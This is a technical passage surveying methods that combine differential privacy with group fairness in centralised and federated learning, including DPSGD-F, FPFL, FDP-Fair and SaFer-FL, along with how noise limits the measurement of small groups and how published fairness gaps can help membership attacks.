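*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) shows that a differentially private classifier cannot both satisfy exact equal opportunity, meaning equal false negative rates across groups, and be more accurate than a model that gives everybody the same answer.

The reason, roughly, is that a single record can break an exact equality. Suppose a model approves exactly 65% of the good borrowers in each of groups A and B, and B has 80 of them. If one more good borrower joins B and the model refuses them, B's rate falls to 64.2%. An algorithm that always returns an exactly fair model may return this model on the smaller dataset but never on the larger one. Under differential privacy, a model that has probability zero on one dataset can have a probability of at most δ on a neighbouring one. If the algorithm is also private,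 it can therefore return almost nothing except models that no extra borrower could make unfair, which are the models that give everybody the same answer.

A tolerance removes this problem. If the algorithm may leave a gap of up to α = 2 points, a model with a gap of one point is acceptable both with and without the extra borrower, so the algorithm can output that model with similar probability on both datasets.

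However, a tolerance is not enough if δ = 0 and the algorithm must never exceed it. Changing k records then changes the probability of producing a given model by a factor of at most e^(kε), so a positive probability cannot become zero. Any model the algorithm can produce on one dataset is therefore possible on every other dataset of the same size. On one of those datasets, the model could approve every good borrower from A and refuse every good borrower from B, a gap of 100 points. *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* proves that under these conditions no algorithm has non-trivial accuracy, whatever the value of ε.

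One option is to accept a small chance of exceeding the tolerance. Another is to allow δ > 0, as Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024) do in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*. Even a tiny δ makes a large difference, because a model that has probability zero on one dataset can then have a probability as high as δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) on a dataset that differs in k records. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this limit passes 1 at k = 13, so it doesn't restrict the model's probability on datasets that differ in 13 or more records.

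A fair, private and accurate model is possible in principle, but good accuracy is not guaranteed. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) showed that when data are long-tailed, meaning that many kinds of example are rare, a private algorithm cannot be accurate overall and also do well on minority subpopulations. Giving up some overall accuracy can restore fairness, even under strict privacy.

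### A clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues developed DPSGD-F, which changes the clipping so that groups with large gradients keep more of their influence.

1. For each group k, count the gradients longer than a base bound C₀ and the gradients no longer than C₀.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the counts.
3. Set the group's own bound to C_k = C₀ · (1 + s_k/s), where s_k is the noisy share of the group's gradients that are longer than C₀, and s is the same share for the whole batch.
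4. Clip each gradient at its group's bound, add up the results, and add noise in proportion to the largest bound.

For example, suppose C₀ = 1. If all of a group's gradients are longer than 1, but only half of the gradients in the whole batch are, the group's bound is 3. The counts use only about 0.01 of ε. DPSGD-F takes slightly fewer steps than ordinary private training so that both use the same total privacy budget. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost compared with training without privacy.

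| Data | Groups | Points lost, ordinary private training | Points lost, DPSGD-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with few 8s | 2s and 8s | 7.1 and 68.1 | 2.8 and 4.3 |
| Adult, original | Men and women | 7.4 and 2.8 | 2.9 and 1.6 |
| Dutch, original | Men and women | 15.3 and 4.7 | 1.6 and 0.9 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Men and women | 8.6 and 24.0 | 2.8 and 4.4 |

Some of this improvement comes from larger bounds, which help every group learn faster. In the digit runs, the largest group bound was close to 3. A single bound of 3 for every group adds about the same noise, but the 8s then lost 20.1 points, compared with 4.3 under separate bounds. Separate bounds therefore helped the 8s well beyond what a larger bound alone did. Xu and colleagues did not report this comparison for the census data, where larger bounds might explain more of the gain.

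DPSGD-F is designed to equalise the loss of accuracy that differential privacy causes in each group, so the groups' final accuracy can still differ. On the original Adult data, accuracy with DPSGD-F was about 73% for men and about 90% for women.

Setting a separate clipping bound for each group also protects the groups unequally. If the bounds are 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority, the noise is large enough to hide a gradient of length 3. A majority member can change the total by at most a third of that, so their guarantee is roughly ε/3, which is stronger than the promised ε that the minority gets.

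An average batch of 256 digits contains only about two 8s, but the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 8, so the estimated share of long gradients among the 8s should be mostly noise. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they deal with this. A developer would probably need to average the counts over many batches.

All of these experiments used data held in one place. Hospitals using example-level privacy could use the same approach, because they clip each record's gradient separately and know each patient's group. Under client-level privacy, a client that holds data from several groups sends one combined update, so there is no separate gradient to clip for each group.

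### Making fairness a constraint

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues designed their method, FPFL, for client-level privacy. It minimises the average loss while requiring

|r − r_a| ≤ α for every group a

where r is an error rate over all clients, such as the false negative rate, and r_a is the same rate in group a. Let v_a be the amount by which group a's gap exceeds the tolerance, or zero if it doesn't. The server keeps a multiplier λ_a for each group, which records how far and for how long the gap has been too wide. After every round it makes two updates:

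λ_a ← λ_a + γ · v_a

θ ← θ − η · (∇L + Σ_a (λ_a + c · v_a) · ∇v_a)

θ is the model's parameters, L is the average loss, γ and η are learning rates, and c sets the strength of an extra penalty. In the Adult experiments, the tolerance α is 0.02, γ = 0.01 and c = 2. A gap of 15 points exceeds the tolerance by 0.13. The penalty immediately gives fairness a weight of 0.26, and the multiplier adds 0.0013 each round the gap stays this wide. Once the gap is within the tolerance, ∇v_a is zero and training reduces only the loss. The multiplier keeps its accumulated value, so if the gap later widens, the correction is stronger than the first time.

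To make these updates, the server needs more than the usual gradient. Each client sends one long vector containing:

- the gradient of the loss on its data
- for each group, the number of relevant examples and the number the model gets wrong
- for each group, the gradient of a smooth estimate of those errors, based on predicted probabilities.

With two groups and p parameters, the vector has 3p + 4 entries instead of p. The client clips the whole vector to a fixed maximum norm, and the server receives only the noisy sum over all clients. Everything the server calculates from that sum has the same privacy guarantee, so the constraint needs no extra privacy budget. But the fairness figures and the ordinary gradient share one clipping bound, and every extra entry has its own noise.

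FPFL cannot use the local steps of federated averaging. On a phone that holds only its owner's data, the rate for the owner's group equals the overall rate, so the gap is zero and the multiplier never changes. Clients therefore send one gradient per round instead.

The next table compares private training at ε = 2 with and without the constraint. The gap is measured as a difference in false negative rates for income and in accuracy for digits.

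| Task | Users per round | Accuracy, without → with constraint | Gap, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, small network | 200 | 82.8% → 79.3% | 17.1 → 6.0 points |
| Income, small network | 1,000 | 84.7% → 85.1% | 14.8 → 0.1 |
| Income, deeper network | 1,000 | 84.7% → 84.8% | 16.7 → 2.7 |
| Digits, noise for 3,383 people | 100 | 80.7% → 9.3% | 40.9 → 1.5 |
| Digits, noise for 338,300 people | 2,000 | 95.1% → 90.3% | 15.7 → 7.4 |
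| Digits, noise for 3.4 million people | 2,000 | 95.1% → 92.7% | 15.3 → 7.3 |

With 1,000 users per round, the constraint nearly removed the income gap without reducing accuracy. The difference between 0.1 and 2.7 points is well within the margin of error, but a fall of about 14 points is not. The comparison favours the constrained models in one respect, because they trained for 250 rounds instead of 1,000 and so needed less noise per round to reach the same ε. With clipping but no noise, the constraint also narrowed the small network's gap from 16.9 points to 1.8 and raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.3%. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues think the constraint makes up for what clipping removes from the gradients of the badly served group.

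The extra penalty matters in the deeper network. Without it (c = 0), the gap stayed at 16.7 points with 1,000 users per round. With 200 users, the gap reached 30.3 points, wider than the 17.4 points of private training with no constraint.

The results on the digits are less encouraging. The constrained model failed completely when the noise was set for the real population. When the noise was set for a population 100 times as large, the gap fell by more than half, but mainly because the model got worse for the majority. If the chalk digits were the worst-served group in both runs, their accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%, while accuracy on the other digits fell from about 97% to 91%. At 1,000 times the population, the chalk digits gained about six points and the others lost about three.

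Even without noise, the digit model's gap on test data exceeded the four-point tolerance, at 4.7 points without clipping and 5.3 with it. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to differences between writers, which can make a model look fair on the clients sampled in one round when it is less fair to the whole population.

### Adjusting the thresholds after training

A model that predicts probabilities can be made fairer without retraining by changing the probability at which it says yes. Xue and Yu do this in FDP-Fair, a method for hospitals or banks that protects individual records. If fairness were no concern, the most accurate rule would approve anyone whose probability of a good outcome is at least ½. With a limit on the demographic parity gap, the most accurate rule uses

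- ½ + τ/(2π_A) for group A, which the model favours
- ½ − τ/(2π_B) for group B

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population and τ is the smallest shift that satisfies the limit. In a bank where 80% of applicants belong to A and 20% to B, τ = 0.08 gives thresholds of 0.55 and 0.30. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because changing its approval rate by one point alters fewer decisions, and so causes fewer mistakes.

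The sites must estimate the probabilities and then τ. Each site splits its records in half and uses one half to estimate the groups' shares and how the probability of a good outcome depends on a person's features. It then adds noise to both estimates. The server combines the sites' estimates, giving more weight to sites with more data or weaker privacy requirements.

The other half of the data is for finding τ. The server needs the approval rates at many possible values of τ, and one person could affect the answer at every value. Asking about 1,024 values separately would therefore require 32 times (√1,024) as much noise in each answer as asking about only one.

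FDP-Fair reduces the noise with a tree of counts. For each person, the site calculates the value of τ at which their decision would change. It counts how many people in each group fall into each of 1,024 narrow intervals of τ, then adds neighbouring counts in pairs to get 512 wider intervals, and so on until two remain. Each person appears in ten counts, one at each level, so the noise in each count is about 3.2 times (√10) that of a single question. The number of people beyond any value of τ is the sum of at most ten of these counts, so its noise is at most ten times that of a single question.

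Noise can make the estimated gap rise where the true gap falls. The server smooths out these reversals and chooses the smallest shift that brings the estimated gap close to the limit. Xue and Yu prove that the true gap then exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, which shrinks with more data or a larger ε.

They also bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the decisions are than those of the best rule that meets the same fairness limit. With S sites, N records per site and the same ε at every site, the bound has four parts. The formulas omit constants and logarithms.

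| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Learning the probabilities | (SN)^(−β(1+κ)/(2β+d)) |
| Learning them privately | (SN²ε²)^(−β(1+κ)/(2β+2d)) |
| Finding τ | (SN)^(−(1+κ)/(2κ)) |
| Finding τ privately | (SN²ε²)^(−(1+κ)/(2κ)) |

Here d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the probability changes with them, and κ is larger when fewer people are close to the threshold. The last two parts disappear if the ordinary rule already meets the limit.

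Suppose five sites have 2,000 records each, with d = 2 and β = κ = 1. At ε = 1, the four parts are about 0.01, 0.004, 0.0001 and 0.00000005. At ε = 0.1, the second part rises to 0.017 and becomes the largest, while the fourth is still only 0.000005. Privately finding one number is much easier than privately learning a function, so most of the loss due to privacy comes from the classifier rather than the fairness correction.

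Splitting the same data among more sites increases the part of the error due to privacy. If T records are divided evenly among S sites, each site has N = T/S records and SN²ε² equals T²ε²/S, so its value with five sites is a fifth of its value with one. In Xue and Yu's simulations with 7,200 records, error rose as the number of servers sharing the data increased from one to five.

In single-server tests on the Adult data and on 40,000 law school records, FDP-Fair kept the parity gap within the chosen limit, and its accuracy approached that of a fair model without privacy as ε grew. The simulations with several servers drew every server's data from the same distribution, as the theory also assumes. How FDP-Fair behaves when clients' data distributions differ is therefore unknown, and Xue and Yu leave that question to future work.

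Ghoukasian and Asoodeh use a simpler correction for data held in one place. It changes randomly chosen decisions until both groups have the same approval rate. In the earlier table of a thousand loan applications, the model approved 50% of A and 32% of B. The correction would refuse 18% of the approved applicants in A and approve about 13% of the refused applicants in B, bringing both rates to 41%. Accuracy would fall from 80% to about 75% in both groups. Shifting the thresholds usually reduces accuracy less, because it changes the decisions the model was least sure about. Random changes can also give two identical applicants different answers.

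Both methods need to know a person's group when making the decision, which the law may forbid. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) raises the same objection to the simpler of its two methods, which equalises odds after training. The other method works during training and does not need to know the group at decision time, but it is more complex.

### Weights and penalties during training

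In SaFer-FL, the reweighting method of El Bacha and colleagues, clients use secure aggregation before training to count the examples in each combination of sex and outcome. Each example's weight is inversely proportional to the count for its combination, so a combination with 100 examples has the same total weight as one with 1,000.

Ordinary averaging without privacy gave equal opportunity gaps of 9.1 points on the film ratings and 12.1 on the criminal records. With SaFer-FL and noise at ε = 1 in each round, the gaps were 0.1 and 7.0 points, and accuracy was about three points lower on both datasets. Reweighting therefore seems to have narrowed the gaps by more than any widening from the noise, although no run added noise without reweighting.

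The comparison also does not hold the privacy guarantee fixed. The total ε over 300 rounds is uncertain, and the server learns the exact counts and sends out weights based on them. Secure aggregation hides each client's counts but adds no noise to the totals. Someone who knew every record except one could use the totals to work out the remaining person's sex and outcome. Adding noise to the counts would fix this and use little of the privacy budget, because the clients compute them only once.

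El Bacha and colleagues attribute some of the improvement over an earlier method to a new way of normalising the weights. This seems unlikely because the normalisation multiplies all the weights by the same number, which cancels out when each client divides by the sum of its weights.

PUFFLE instead adds a penalty for unfairness to private training. In the experiments described earlier, its parity gap for predicting income was much narrower than an ordinary model's, with almost no loss of accuracy. For detecting people in photographs, its gap was narrower than with plain private training, but its precision was lower. RESFL's better results in that experiment don't show that the gap can be closed under the same privacy guarantee, because RESFL has no stated (ε, δ) guarantee.

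### Measuring small groups through noise

A server that corrects a gap must first estimate it from noisy totals. Suppose a group has n good borrowers in a round and the model refuses a share r of them. The server sees both the number refused and n itself with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The error in its estimate of r then has a standard deviation of about

σ · √(1 + r²) / n

so a group one tenth as large has ten times the error.

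In the Adult experiments, a round of 1,000 users included about 2,000 records, with about 400 from high-income men and 67 from high-income women. If σ were 5 and the model missed 35% of these women and 20% of these men, the noise would cause errors of about 8 points in the measured miss rate for women and 1.3 points in the rate for men. With 200 users per round, the error for women would be about 40 points.

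Small samples cause errors even without noise. A random sample of 67 women gives a standard error of about six points, but FPFL's tolerance was two points, so a single round could not show whether the model met that limit. The method can work only because errors in different rounds partly cancel out, and they cancel less well when the noise is so large that the server often misidentifies the worse-off group. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found that in the runs that failed, the correction often changed sign and so pushed the model the wrong way.

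Measuring the gap once, after training, is much easier. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh add noise with a scale of 1/(nε₀) to a group's approval rate, where n is the number of people in the group and ε₀ is the budget for that measurement. With ε₀ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for the bank's 200 applicants from group B and 0.35 points for the 800 from group A. These budgets add to the training budget, so a developer who must stay within a total of ε = 2 and uses 0.5 for each group has only 1 left for training.

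If people do not trust the server with their group label at all, each phone can randomise the label before sending it. As described earlier, this makes groups look more alike than they are. The probability of a false label is known, so the server can correct for this on average. With two groups of equal size at ε = 1, it would multiply the apparent gap by about 2.2. The sampling error grows by the same factor, so the server needs nearly five times as many people for the same precision. That may be feasible for a phone company with millions of users, but not for a few clinics.

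### How fairness figures can help an attacker

Publishing or sharing a fairness gap can weaken privacy. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, used a model's fairness gap to improve a membership attack. Such attacks often train "shadow" models that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow models were trained on, they can learn how a model behaves on its training records.

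The attack also makes the shadow models imitate the target's unfairness. It first trains a generator of synthetic records with an adjustable fairness setting, λ. Each unit increase in λ reduced the fairness gap of models trained on the records by about 0.4. For example, if the starting gap is 0.30 and the target's gap is 0.10, the attacker sets λ to 0.5. The attacker then trains shadow models on the synthetic records and an attack model on the shadow models' predictions.

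On the Adult data, the attack's accuracy rose from 50% to 63% as the shadow models' equal opportunity gap came closer to the target model's. Matching the demographic parity gap helped the attack slightly less. The method cannot imitate a model that is less fair than the generator's starting point.

This attack mainly shows the risk from figures that the privacy guarantee does not cover. In FairFed, for example, clients send the server their fairness gaps along with their updates. If a guarantee covered both the model and the gap, an attacker who started with a 50% chance of guessing correctly could reach at most 62% at ε = 0.5 and 88% at ε = 2. The guarantee at ε = 2 would therefore not rule out an attack as successful as this one.

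Changing clients' weights can also shift privacy risk from some clients to others. Bendoukha and colleagues trained a model on two clients' data with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model behaved almost the same on the second client's records as on records outside the training data, but its predictions on the first client's records revealed more about whether those records had been used in training. Raising a client's weight to improve fairness may therefore expose that client more, unless clipping and noise limit its influence.

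Their remedy is to encrypt the updates and the fairness gaps, so that the server calculates the weights without seeing either. This added about 5% to the computation for models with up to two million parameters. They argue that the encryption's small approximation errors also provide differential privacy, because they behave like Gaussian noise. That protection is stronger when the errors are larger relative to what one record can change, but engineers usually want such errors to be as small as possible.

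### Whether the remedies survive a test shift

Of the methods described here, only PUFFLE and RESFL have results under changed test conditions, which come from the simulated driving experiment. PUFFLE held up much better than plain private training in full cloud, but only slightly better in half-strength fog. The main experiments on DPSGD-F, FPFL, FDP-Fair and SaFer-FL tested the models on data like the training data.

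A correction can fail under a shift even if the model's error rates stay the same. After Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's random changes, the bank approves 41% of applicants in each group. In B, it approves about 70% of good borrowers and 22% of bad ones. If it opens a branch where only 20% of B's applicants would repay, instead of 40%, its approval rate for B falls to about 32% there. This creates a parity gap of more than nine points, while the equal opportunity gap stays at about four. A change in the number of applicants from each group would affect neither gap. But if B's good borrowers at the new branch have different incomes or credit histories, both gaps can change.

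Corrections made after training are easier to repair. If the bank knows the outcomes of enough applicants at the new branch, it can estimate new thresholds from a fresh set of noisy counts without retraining the model. With FPFL, it would have to retrain the model under the constraint, using more privacy budget and many more rounds of communication. But if the new branch has only a few dozen applicants from group B, the bank could not measure the gap well enough to correct it with either method.
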